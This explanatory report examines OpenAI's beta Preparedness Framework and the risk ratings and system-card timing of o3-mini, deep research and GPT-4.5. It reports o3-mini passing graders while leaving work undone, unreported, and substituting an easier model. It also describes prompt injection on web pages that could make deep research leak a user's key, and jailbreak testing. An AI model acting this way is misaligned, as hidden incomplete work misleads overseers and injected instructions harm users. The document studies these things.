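# OpenAI's o3-mini, Deep Research and GPT-4.5 launches under the beta Preparedness Framework

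## What OpenAI's framework required before a release

OpenAI released three products between 31 January and 27 February 2025 and published a system card, its safety report on a model or product, for each. The earliest was o3-mini, which OpenAI (2025) described as a faster reasoning model that is particularly effective at coding. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Deep research, described in OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), is an agent that searches the web in many steps and writes a report with citations. It runs on an early version of o3, a larger reasoning model. GPT-4.5 is a general-purpose model that OpenAI released as a "research preview". The *GPT-4.5 system card* calls it OpenAI's largest and most knowledgeable model so far.

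OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risk at the time was its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023. OpenAI defined catastrophic risk as the risk of hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or of severe harm or death for many people. It rated each model in four "tracked categories": cybersecurity, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats), persuasion, and model autonomy, which covers a model's ability to act on its own, acquire resources, copy itself or improve AI systems. OpenAI replaced the beta on 15 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, o3 and o4-mini were the first models launched under the replacement, so the beta governed the earlier launches of o3-mini, Deep Research and GPT-4.5.

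### Testing the model

OpenAI promised to run the same evaluations on two versions of each model, one without safety training and safeguards (pre-mitigation) and one with them (post-mitigation). In practice, OpenAI trains a separate pre-mitigation model, used only for research, to help with any request, including unsafe ones, because refusals would make the model look less capable than it is. OpenAI uses the pre-mitigation score to help decide how tightly to secure the model and which safeguards to build, and the post-mitigation score to measure the remaining risk.

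For the pre-mitigation score, OpenAI said it would test for the "worst known case". It would test base models with well-made prompts, and also versions fine-tuned (given extra training) for the particular misuse in question, with no safeguards in place. An earlier passage of the same document refers to "fine-tuning or other domain-specific enhancements" and gives tailored prompts as an example, so someone who read only that passage could conclude that good prompting was enough. The passage on pre-mitigation testing is more specific and requires both. OpenAI also aimed for the worst known case in its post-mitigation tests, though it did not mention fine-tuning there. Whether it kept the fine-tuning promise in early 2025 was later disputed.

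OpenAI committed to testing "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", before, during and after training. This included testing after any major algorithmic breakthrough and whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for more efficient algorithms) more than doubled. The Preparedness team, which runs the tests, also had to send a monthly report to management and the board, who could change the interval. OpenAI did not explicitly say that the tests had to run on the exact version it would release. But its release rule depended on a model's score after safeguards, which makes little sense unless the tested version is at least close to the released one. OpenAI also describes a final round of tests before launch in the system cards for o3-mini and deep research.

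### Turning scores into levels

Each category has four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. Low means roughly that the model adds little to what people can already do; in CBRN, for example, it is about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. Critical covers extreme cases, such as a model that can escape OpenAI's security and take its own weights with it. The boundary that matters for a release is between Medium and High, which OpenAI defined as follows (condensed):

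| Category | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes attackers much more productive at key tasks, such as turning a known exploit into an attack; OpenAI's example is a time saving of more than 2x | With tools and no human help, develops high-value exploits against hardened targets; or carries out a whole operation from a detailed strategy |
| CBRN | Gives existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat; or gives people with only basic training, such as an introductory biology course, meaningfully better help in creating a threat |
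| Persuasion | Produces content about as persuasive as ordinary human writing or conversation, such as an op-ed in a reputable outlet | Produces content as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" |
| Model autonomy | Reliably chains varied actions and acquires resources; or, with basic scaffolding, completes well-specified coding tasks with off-the-shelf software in a small, self-contained codebase | Completes open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks in a production codebase that would be a significant step towards self-improvement |

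A model reaches Medium on autonomy if it has either of two abilities. The first is carrying out a series of actions that bring in resources, and OpenAI's examples are starting a rented server on Amazon's cloud and completing a paid job on the freelance site Fiverr. The second is solving well-specified programming tasks with only basic scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). A model should therefore be rated Low only if it has neither ability. o3-mini was OpenAI's first model to reach Medium in this category, which OpenAI attributed to improved coding and research engineering.

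None of these definitions sets a cutoff score. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and left the details to the scorecard, the table of ratings that it would keep for its models. The framework's sample scorecard uses placeholders instead of numbers. In one example, contestants in a hacking challenge score less than "X%" higher with ChatGPT's help. By 2025 OpenAI was setting thresholds on what it called indicator evaluations, tests whose results it maps to possible risk levels. According to the o3-mini and deep research system cards, a score that meets or nearly meets an indicator's threshold leads to further analysis before the risk level is decided, so crossing a threshold does not by itself raise the rating. The ratings therefore depend a good deal on judgement, and an outsider checking one needs the reasoning as well as the scores.

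### Who decides, and by what rules

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a panel from across the company, exercises this judgement. OpenAI's leadership, in consultation with the board, appoints its members and chair for terms that rotate yearly. The SAG weighs the evidence and recommends a level and any action to take. OpenAI asked it to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" without compromising safety, and to treat a pause in deployment or development as a last resort.

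The Safety Advisory Group only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. Leadership can act without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster". The board receives the documentation and may reverse a decision. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter. That committee can delay a major release until OpenAI has resolved safety concerns, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), prepared for the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

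OpenAI may release a model only if its post-mitigation score is Medium or below in every category, and may develop it further only if every such score is High or below. A model with three Lows and a High therefore stays unreleased until safeguards bring the High down. Those safeguards need not change the model itself, since OpenAI counted restricting access to trusted parties as a possible mitigation. If a model's pre-mitigation score reaches High in any category, or OpenAI forecasts that it will, the company must also strengthen its defences against theft of the model.

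OpenAI rated none of the three products above Medium in any category, so none of these early 2025 releases depended on safeguards to lower a score. Each depended instead on tests strong enough to rule out a High rating, which is why the promises about fine-tuning and the worst known case matter so much.

The framework did not require an outside audit before each launch. It said qualified, independent third parties would audit OpenAI's scorecard evaluations, either by reproducing the results or by reviewing the methods. These audits would follow a schedule set by the SAG or take place when leadership or the board asked for one. In the framework's example of a model rated High for persuasion, an audit does come before release, provided OpenAI can find "qualified and effective auditors". OpenAI also said it would continue to give researchers and governments access for testing around model releases,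 but it did not commit to a schedule.

### Where the promise to publish comes from

In the framework, OpenAI committed to keeping a scorecard and updating it often, but not to publishing it. Reports and decisions would be visible to the board and within OpenAI, with redactions where internal secrecy required them, but OpenAI made no similar promise to the public. System cards appear once, in a list of existing safety practices that the new rules would "augment". A late or missing system card would not in itself break any rule of the beta framework.

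The duty to report predates the Preparedness Framework. In July 2023, OpenAI and several other AI companies made voluntary commitments to the US government, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the sixth, the companies agreed to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should cover safety evaluations (including those for dangerous capabilities, as far as disclosure is responsible), significant limitations, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. OpenAI posted the same text on its site in *Moving AI governance forward*, and later described the Preparedness Framework as one more way of meeting these commitments.

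It is unclear which models are "within scope". The commitments cover only generative models that are, overall, more powerful than "the current industry frontier", and the examples of that frontier include GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. If "current" means July 2023, GPT-4.5 and deep research are very probably covered. o3-mini, a small model that is strongest in reasoning and code, is probably covered too, but this is less certain. If the frontier moves as new models come out, a company has to produce a report only when its model is more powerful than everything already on the market. In that case, o3-mini probably falls outside the commitments, and GPT-4.5 may too. The list of named models favours the fixed reading. However, the companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on the same issues came into force, and a threshold fixed in 2023 would have covered nearly every serious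 model within a couple of years, which favours the moving reading.

OpenAI renewed the promise in May 2024, when it and 15 other companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories affirmed they would publicly report their models' or systems' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. They also promised to be open with the public about how they assess and manage risk, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Anna Makanju, named the Preparedness Framework as an example of the practices the agreement would spread.

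The Seoul text covers highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This frontier moves as models improve, but a product only has to match it to be covered, and the word "systems" includes an agent like deep research. It is less clear whether the text covers GPT-4.5. The AI newsletter Interconnects reported in its post *GPT-4.5* that the first version of the model's system card contained the sentence "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", and that OpenAI's updated card did not. If the sentence was right, OpenAI could argue that neither the 2024 commitments nor the moving-frontier reading of the 2023 ones required a report on GPT-4.5.

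Neither agreement sets a deadline for publication, so a company could publish weeks after a launch and still satisfy the wording. That would hardly serve the purpose, since the 2023 signatories acknowledged that people should understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems they use. OpenAI did set a limit on timing for one of the three products. In its update for the Paris summit, it linked its system cards to the voluntary commitments and said it would publish one for deep research before expanding access. Paying "Pro" subscribers already had access at that point.

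### What changed in April 2025

OpenAI issued the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) six and a half weeks after the GPT-4.5 launch. The new version kept the High and Critical levels but dropped Low and Medium because, OpenAI said, they had played no operational part in its preparedness work. A model that reaches High now needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, whereas the beta required a post-mitigation score of Medium. OpenAI also replaced repeat capability tests on the safeguarded model, an approach it now called flawed, with direct assessments of each safeguard.

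OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It argued that persuasion did not fit the new criteria for a tracked risk, and said it would handle the problem through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of misuse. It also split up model autonomy. AI self-improvement became a tracked category, with the High threshold set at the equivalent of giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Long-range autonomy and the ability to replicate and survive independently became "research categories", which OpenAI studies but does not subject to the same release thresholds. OpenAI also made nuclear and radiological threats a research category, but kept biological and chemical threats as a tracked one. The web edition of OpenAI's deep research card, dated 25 February 2025, contains a table of these newer thresholds.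 The table can mislead readers because the card's evaluations follow the beta's four categories.

OpenAI has since narrowed its testing promise. It now promises to test a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at its highest settings and with the best scaffolds available. The beta also explicitly promised tests of versions fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. The current framework gives fine-tuning as an example of what to do when OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, so it no longer makes that explicit promise for models that stay on the company's own servers.

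OpenAI's commitments on publication changed in the opposite direction. For "major deployments", it now promises to publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each tracked category and its reasons for deploying, with redactions where necessary. The framework still sets no deadline for doing so. OpenAI said in the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), that it would continue to publish its findings "with each frontier model release", as it had done for products including o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5.

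## Whether the risk ratings matched the test results

OpenAI rated all three products Medium overall, but the ratings by category differed.

| Category | o3-mini | Deep research | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Medium | Low |
| CBRN | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Persuasion | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Model autonomy | Medium | Medium | Low |

o3-mini was the first OpenAI model at Medium for autonomy, and deep research was the first at Medium for cybersecurity. The Safety Advisory Group gave o3-mini the same ratings with and without its safeguards, "to err on the side of caution", so the model's training to refuse dangerous requests earned it no credit.

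### How o3-mini reached Medium on autonomy

OpenAI based o3-mini's autonomy rating on SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether a model can fix real problems in open-source software. The model receives a project's code from before the fix and a description of the problem, then writes a change without seeing the tests used to grade it. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 problems, the ones it had validated on its own systems.

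OpenAI published two scores for o3-mini, 22 points apart. The version it planned to launch scored 39% with Agentless, an open-source scaffold that OpenAI had adopted for o1 because o1 could not run code or edit files. A slightly different, non-final version scored 61% with OpenAI's internal tools, which let a model repeatedly edit files and debug its work.

| Model | Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified | Autonomy rating |
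|---|---|---|---|
| o1, in its own card | Agentless | 40.9% | Low |
| o1, in the o3-mini card | Agentless | 48% | Low |
| o3-mini, launch candidate | Agentless | 39% | Medium |
| o3-mini, non-final checkpoint | Internal tools | 61% | Medium |
| Deep research | Internal tools | 68% | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 | Not stated | 38% | Low |

With the same scaffold, o3-mini did worse than a model OpenAI had rated Low. Its promotion to Medium depended on the 61% score. Some of the 22-point gap may come from the different checkpoint, but OpenAI describes the difference between checkpoints as slight, so the tools probably account for most of the gap.

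OpenAI was right to use the higher score, because the framework bases ratings on the worst known case. If a model can fix 61% of the problems with good tools, its score with poor tools is a weak measure of the risk. The odd rating may be o1's, since OpenAI rated that model Low even though it acknowledged in the o1 card that better scaffolding, more computing at answer time or fine-tuning would probably raise its score. The framework's coding route to Medium assumes only "basic scaffolding", and it is debatable whether OpenAI's internal tools are basic, but rating o3-mini Medium was the cautious choice.

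The Medium rating did not depend on the other route to it, acquiring resources. OpenAI gave o3-mini tasks such as setting up a server that runs another AI model. It occasionally passed the automatic grader, but OpenAI's staff read the passing attempts and found that it had left major parts undone without reporting this. In several, it had used an easier model instead of the one the task specified.

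GPT-4.5's rating is harder to assess. OpenAI (2025) reported that it scored 38% on SWE-bench Verified but didn't name the scaffold. If the scaffold was Agentless, GPT-4.5 scored within a point of o3-mini's launch candidate and still got a lower rating. If the internal tools had also added 22 points, as they did for o3-mini, GPT-4.5 would have reached 60%, level with the score that earned o3-mini its Medium rating.

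GPT-4.5's Low rating is defensible, because the model did worse than deep research on other tests. On the resource-acquisition tasks, where models do use tools, GPT-4.5 scored 40% and deep research 78%. On SWE-Lancer, a set of real freelance software jobs, GPT-4.5 solved 20% of the coding tasks and deep research about 46%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran quick experiments on an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 and placed it between GPT-4o and o1, both of which were weaker than deep research on OpenAI's coding tests. All the ratings would also fit a single cutoff between 48% and 61%, though OpenAI published no such number. A GPT-4.5 score with the internal tools would have settled the matter.

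Setup can greatly affect scores on this test. Scores improved significantly when the research group Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026, according to the group's *SWE-bench Verified*.

### The line between Medium and High

A High rating requires a model to do open-ended, novel machine-learning work, which is far more than fixing well-described bugs. OpenAI's most direct test of this uses its own pull requests, the code changes its employees submit for review. The model is given the code as it stood before a change and a description of what to change, and it edits the files. Hidden tests then check the result.

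o3-mini scored 0%, both with and without safeguards. OpenAI suspected that the model followed instructions poorly and was confused about how to call its tools. It kept trying to use a command-line tool that did not exist, despite repeated examples and corrections. A zero reached this way is weak evidence about research ability, because a determined user might fix the problem with some fine-tuning or a different interface. The framework's worst-case standard would seem to require OpenAI to try.

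Even so, other results make Medium the more likely rating. MLE-bench tests models on 75 machine-learning competitions from the site Kaggle, and o3-mini won at least a bronze medal in 11% of them. When both models had ten attempts at each competition, the older o1-preview won medals in 37%, over ten points more than o3-mini.

Deep research had no such trouble with tools. OpenAI found that it beat o1 by 30 points on the pull requests, though OpenAI had fixed some faulty grading since testing o1 and estimated that this could add one to five points to o1's score. The GPT-4.5 card puts deep research 35 points above GPT-4.5, so its own score must have been at least 35%. OpenAI kept the rating at Medium because it said deep research "still performs poorly on evaluations designed to test real-world ML research", the same words it had used for o3-mini, which scored zero.

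The case for High starts from that sentence. OpenAI lists the pull requests under "real world ML research tasks" and says they measure progress towards automating the job of an OpenAI research engineer. These are changes to a working codebase at a leading AI company, and deep research could make at least a third of them. It is hard to call that poor performance without knowing what score would have counted as good. MLE-bench is also weak evidence against a High rating. Deep research scored 11% on it, exactly like o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5, which is strange because it was far ahead of them on most other engineering tests. OpenAI ran deep research with its internal tools and the others with a different agent, so the tie may partly reflect the setup.

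One argument against a High rating is that the pull-request test gives the model a description of the required change. The work is well specified because someone else has already decided what is worth doing and roughly how, but the definition of High requires open-ended and novel tasks. A model could pass every one of these tests without having a research idea of its own. Deep research also scored 79% on coding questions from OpenAI's job interviews, below o3-mini's 92%. OpenAI cautions that even strong results on those questions only cover tasks of about an hour, while real research takes months or years.

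Medium fits the definition better. Later evidence supports this rating. In April 2025 OpenAI judged the finished o3, an early version of which powers deep research, to be below High for AI self-improvement, though it had rewritten the threshold by then. But the rating depends on how demanding the definition is, and OpenAI's stated reason for the rating was weak. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi, an early critic, welcomed the policy overall but said the High threshold for autonomy seemed too high. If so, OpenAI could apply its definition correctly and still wait too long to act.

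### What OpenAI later found wrong with SWE-bench Verified

A year after these launches, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test that had raised o3-mini to Medium. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details missing from the problem description, such as the name of a new function, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

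Those 138 problems were selected because they were hard, so the figure does not apply to the whole set, but it does mean that about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, were faulty. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%.

OpenAI also found that the training data of newer models included some of the answers. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact human-written fix for one problem, and models from Anthropic and Google reproduced details of fixes. By September 2026 the top score had reached 97%, according to *SWE-bench Verified* by Vals AI, which no longer runs the test on new models.

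It is unclear how much this undermines the 2025 ratings, because tests that reject correct answers lower a model's score, while remembered answers raise it. OpenAI did not report a contamination check on o3-mini, though it already considered the benchmark contaminated when it tested deep research. OpenAI still maintains that the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress after its release in August 2024, and the scores of 61% and 68% are well below the level at which faulty problems would dominate the results.

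In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed changes that had passed the automatic grader and would have rejected many of them. The human-written fixes in METR's sample were also small, averaging about 17 changed lines. These findings don't rule out a Medium rating, which requires only well-specified coding tasks, but they are a reason not to read a score of 61% as the ability to do 61% of an engineer's job.

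### Cybersecurity

OpenAI based its cybersecurity ratings on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. It used more than 100 challenges across three difficulty levels and counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded within 12 attempts.

| Model | High school | Collegiate | Professional | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
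| o3-mini | 61% | 21% | 21% | Low |
| Deep research, no browsing | 82% | 55% | 47% | Medium |
| Deep research, browsing | 92% | 91% | 70% | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 | 53% | 16% | 2% | Low |

Deep research's jump from 55% to 91% on collegiate hacking challenges came mostly from looking things up online rather than from greater hacking skill. The challenges were public, and people who had solved them had posted their methods, sometimes including the hidden text the model had to find. OpenAI removed the attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions. It then compared success rates for a single attempt, because some challenges no longer had 12 clean attempts. The collegiate rate fell from 56.8% to 39%, the professional rate from 29.6% to 17.7%, and the high-school rate from 62.9% to 59.1%. These lower rates were within the margin of error of the scores without browsing.

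On OpenAI's own tests, the Medium rating holds with or without this correction. Deep research met the Medium threshold without browsing, and it stayed below the High threshold even with every contaminated attempt included.

The CTF challenges don't closely match what the Medium and High ratings describe. Medium is about helping human attackers, while CTFs measure what a model can do alone. A model could fail most of the challenges and still save a skilled attacker a lot of time, so o3-mini's 21% and GPT-4.5's 2% are imperfect evidence for Low. High involves attacks on well-defended targets, but as OpenAI noted, a CTF player knows a weakness exists, gets a hint and faces no defenders. OpenAI promised to build a more realistic simulated network.

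By July 2025, OpenAI had tested whether models could attack two simulated networks, one resembling a small online retailer's. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that no tested model, including o3, completed either attack unaided or with a rough plan, although o3 completed both when OpenAI supplied part of the attack code. These results support keeping deep research below High better than any evidence OpenAI had in February.

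### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats

OpenAI rated all three products Medium because it judged that they could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. The results closest to High were in two different areas.

To assess radiological and nuclear risk, OpenAI had ten experts question a version of o3-mini without safeguards. The experts first studied the framework's risk levels and took a screening quiz. They rated 61 of their 123 conversations Low, 54 Medium and eight High. Several other experts then reviewed the eight High ratings and lowered them all to Medium or Low. When OpenAI gave the same prompts to the model with safeguards, its answers were all rated Low, and most were refusals.

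Second opinions on the most alarming results are sensible, and a few false alarms among 123 conversations would be unsurprising. But OpenAI did not explain what the first experts had got wrong, and it mentioned no similar review of the conversations rated Low or Medium. If only the High ratings were reviewed, the review could only correct ratings that were too high. OpenAI also used no classified information, and it acknowledged that this limited its ability to assess some steps of weapons development.

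OpenAI's tone on biological risk changed within a month. In the o3-mini card, it wrote that its models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because the work requires laboratory skills that the models could not replace. On 25 February, OpenAI wrote in the deep research card that several evaluations indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would be rated High. It expected models to reach that level "in the near future".

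The scores behind this were mixed. Deep research scored 72% on multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, above the 80th-percentile score of 63% among PhD experts. On open-ended questions that required finding and fixing errors in laboratory procedures, it scored 28%, below the median expert's 42%. Outside experts who tried the model thought the average novice would not be "fully enabled" by it.

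By OpenAI's own account, the forecast came true in less than five months. On 17 July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High for biological and chemical risk. The agent was a successor that combined deep research with the ability to operate a web browser. OpenAI chose the rating as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It cited a series of small improvements over models that had been "already on the cusp". Experts who tested the agent still found that inexperienced users would need practical laboratory skills, and that some of its errors could set people back by months.

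So part of what changed was OpenAI's standard of proof. In February it rated a model close to the High threshold as Medium, while in July it rated a somewhat better model High without conclusive evidence that the model had crossed that threshold. If OpenAI had been as cautious in February, it might well have rated deep research High too, which would have blocked its release without further safeguards. In favour of the February decision, the July agent did have new abilities. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that tested it, found it better than o3 at tasks that depend on gathering and analysing many sources.

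### Persuasion

OpenAI measured persuasion mainly with posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Human raters scored replies from models and people. A reply from o3-mini or deep research had roughly an 80–90% chance of beating a randomly chosen human reply, about the same as GPT-4o's. OpenAI treated this as human-level persuasion, which fits the framework's Medium rating, and reserved "clear superhuman performance" for results above the 95th percentile.

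For GPT-4.5, OpenAI reported only two games played against another AI model. GPT-4.5 talked GPT-4o into donating money in 57% of conversations, often by asking for just two or three dollars, and tricked it into saying a secret word in 72%. OpenAI called these results state of the art, although o3-mini without safeguards had reached 79% and 73%. Neither game involves persuading a person, so they offer little basis for deciding between a Medium and a High rating.

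OpenAI said in the deep research and GPT-4.5 system cards that it was reconsidering how it tested persuasion, because the influence campaigns it had detected often relied on repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which a test of a single well-written argument does not measure. It also argued that deep research was too slow and expensive for mass persuasion. That is reasonable for deep research, but it does not apply to o3-mini, which OpenAI had built to be fast.

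## Whether the system cards came out on time

OpenAI published the system cards for o3-mini and GPT-4.5 on the day each model launched. It published the deep research system card 23 days after paying customers first got the product.

| Product | First public access | Wider access | System card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | Card already out | 31 January 2025 | None |
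| Deep research | 2 February 2025 (Pro plan) | 5 February (Pro plan in the UK, Switzerland and the EEA); 25 February (Plus plan) | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 (Pro plan) | Card already out | 27 February 2025 | None |

### The deep research delay

On 2 February OpenAI opened deep research to subscribers of ChatGPT Pro, its $200-a-month plan, with a limit of 100 queries each per month. The launch post, OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), originally gave no risk rating. OpenAI expected to bring the tool to the cheaper Plus plan in about a month, after more rigorous testing, if "all safety checks" still met its standards. On 3 February it added a note to the post that gave the early version of o3 behind the product an overall risk rating of Medium and promised a system card "when we widen access to Plus users".

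On 5 February OpenAI extended deep research to Pro subscribers in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. On 7 February, in its update for the Paris summit, OpenAI promised to publish the system card "before we expand access". It published the card and rolled out deep research to Plus subscribers on 25 February. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted both on his blog that day.

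The European extension broke neither promise, because it came two days before the one made on 7 February, and the one made on 3 February concerned only Plus users. A copy of the launch page from 21 February shows that OpenAI had announced no further expansion by then. Whether OpenAI kept the promise as worded therefore depends on whether the card went up before Plus subscribers got access on 25 February, and the dates alone can't settle that. Either way, nobody outside the company had time to read the card and object before the expansion.

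The 7 February wording could still give a wrong impression. OpenAI had just added 32 countries without publishing a card, but a summit delegate who read that a card would come before OpenAI expanded access might well have assumed that no expansion had happened yet.

OpenAI later said it had completed safety testing, Preparedness evaluations and governance reviews before the Pro launch. It said this work had shown it ways to improve its testing methods, so it did more human and automated testing "for select risks" before the wider release. If this is accurate, OpenAI tested before releasing, as the beta framework set out, and only the publication was late. But OpenAI doesn't say in this account which of the card's results it already had on 2 February, so outsiders can't check how much evidence supported the first release.

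The extra testing is a fair reason for the final card to have come later, but a weaker one for publishing only an overall rating until then. OpenAI could have published the results it had and revised them afterwards, much as it replaced the first version of its GPT-4.5 card with an updated one.

Because of the delay, the public also didn't know until 25 February that deep research was the first OpenAI model rated Medium for cybersecurity, or that OpenAI thought its models were close to helping novices make known biological threats. Pro subscribers used the product for more than three weeks without the card's warning about prompt injection, which was of direct use to them. Deep research reads web pages that strangers have written, and a page can contain hidden instructions meant to hijack the model. In the card, OpenAI gives the example of a user who includes a secret access key in a question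 about code, which an attacker might then trick the model into leaking. OpenAI's defences against prompt injection did well in its tests, but the company expected some real attacks to be more advanced than the ones it had tried.

### Whether a paid launch is a public release

Critics objected that deep research was already in use. Saahil Gupta's petition, *Demand for Immediate Release of OpenAI's Deep Research System Card*, asked why OpenAI was holding back safety documentation for a product that Pro users already had. Only 15 people signed it, but others who followed AI safety closely made the same objection, because they considered a product released once anyone could buy it.

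OpenAI called the Pro launch of deep research a "limited release" and treated the system card as due when access widened. In the Paris update, it promised the card in the same passage where it listed the cards it had published since signing the voluntary commitments. OpenAI did not argue that deep research needed no card, so the disagreement was over when the card was due.

The text of the 2023 commitments supports the critics on what counts as a release. It requires reports for significant new "public releases", with no exception for expensive ones. Pro subscribers didn't have to apply or show any credentials. The $200 price kept numbers down, but it would hardly have stopped someone who seriously wanted to misuse the tool. Paying for a subscription also doesn't make someone a trusted party, so limiting access to Pro subscribers wasn't the safeguard in OpenAI's framework of restricting a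 model to trusted parties. One aim of the White House (2023) text is to help users understand the systems they use, and those users included Pro subscribers from the first day.

Deep research was also new enough to qualify, because it gave the public its first access to any version of the full o3 model. OpenAI didn't release o3 under its own name until 16 April.

Neither the 2023 nor the 2024 commitments set a deadline, which supports OpenAI's case on timing. At launch, OpenAI had also published part of what the commitments call for. It warned in the launch post that deep research could invent facts, had trouble telling authoritative information from rumour, and often failed to convey uncertainty. The post did not include the safety evaluations or adversarial testing results that the 2023 commitments also call for.

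A limited release reduces some risk because fewer people can misuse the product and the company can find problems before millions have it. That is a good reason to launch in stages, but it doesn't justify launching the first stage without a system card. GPT-4.5 also went to Pro subscribers first, and OpenAI published its card the same day.

The critics have the stronger argument, because the Pro launch was a public release in the ordinary sense and a safety report is most useful when people start using the product. But the only deadlines OpenAI had accepted were its own promises of 3 and 7 February, and the published dates don't show that it broke either.

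### "Not a frontier model"

The GPT-4.5 card was on time, but its first version contained an argument that could have excused OpenAI from publishing it. In the section on Preparedness evaluations, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.5 "is not a frontier model", meaning one of the most advanced, because it had no "net-new frontier capabilities" compared with earlier reasoning models and did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of the Preparedness tests. But OpenAI also wrote that GPT-4.5 was its largest language model and more than ten times as computationally efficient as GPT-4.

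Interconnects found the sentence peculiar and said the card was the first material on GPT-4.5 that the public saw. OpenAI left the sentence out of its updated card. Fortune (2025) quoted it as a sign of OpenAI's ambivalence about its own model, alongside chief executive Sam Altman's warning that GPT-4.5 "won't crush benchmarks". Both outlets read the sentence as a comment on how good the model was, not as a claim about whether OpenAI owed the public a report.

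But the label matters for reporting, because OpenAI wrote in the Paris update that it regularly publishes system cards for "new frontier AI systems". If OpenAI alone decides which models are at the frontier, it also decides which ones get a card.

The sentence was partly right about GPT-4.5. The model mostly trailed OpenAI's reasoning models on the dangerous capabilities that the framework tracks, but in the same card OpenAI called its persuasion results state of the art. A single label is too broad, because a model can lag in hacking or laboratory work and still lead in other areas.

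A company has a reasonable case for reporting less on a weaker model if it has already tested and released a more capable one. The weaker model probably adds little to the risk of catastrophe, and fully evaluating it takes time that the safety staff could spend on the next model.

That case is about what a model can do, but a system card also reports how well a model refuses unsafe requests, and a less capable model isn't necessarily better at refusing. OpenAI tested models against the most effective tenth of a set of published jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). GPT-4.5, which OpenAI said was not at the frontier, scored 0.34 for safety, far below o1's 0.87. Without a card, customers could not have learned this from OpenAI.

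OpenAI did publish a card for GPT-4.5, so the sentence did not deprive the public of one. In April 2025, OpenAI applied the same reasoning to GPT-4.1 and released it to developers without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. CyberScoop reported that this departed from OpenAI's practice with earlier fine-tuned models. It also departed from the list in the Paris update, which includes cards for the image generator DALL·E 3 and the video generator Sora, although neither is an obvious source of help with weapons or hacking.

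Outside testers partly filled the gap. SplxAI, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse, according to CyberScoop. SplxAI has a commercial interest in finding such problems, and its result concerns safeguards, not catastrophic capabilities. But a system card would have covered safeguards, and developers were already building products on the model.

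On 14 May OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to paying ChatGPT users and made the smaller GPT-4.1 mini the fallback model for free users. Anyone with an account could now reach a model from a family that had no system card. OpenAI wrote in its release notes that both models had gone through its standard safety evaluations, and it pointed readers to detailed results in its new Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of test scores. OpenAI thus published some safety reporting about a month after developers got the models.

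Whether this met the 2023 commitments again depends on whether the frontier they refer to is fixed or moves as models improve. If it is fixed, OpenAI had very probably committed to publishing a report on GPT-4.1. If it moves, OpenAI's excuse is valid, and will be for every model that is a step behind the best one available, however many people use it.

### The Pro models

A related complaint came up in March 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro together on 5 March. The system card it published is for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Critics argued that GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best system in the world for several tasks that matter for catastrophic risk, including biological research, and that OpenAI had released it without any public safety results. They said the same had happened with GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025.

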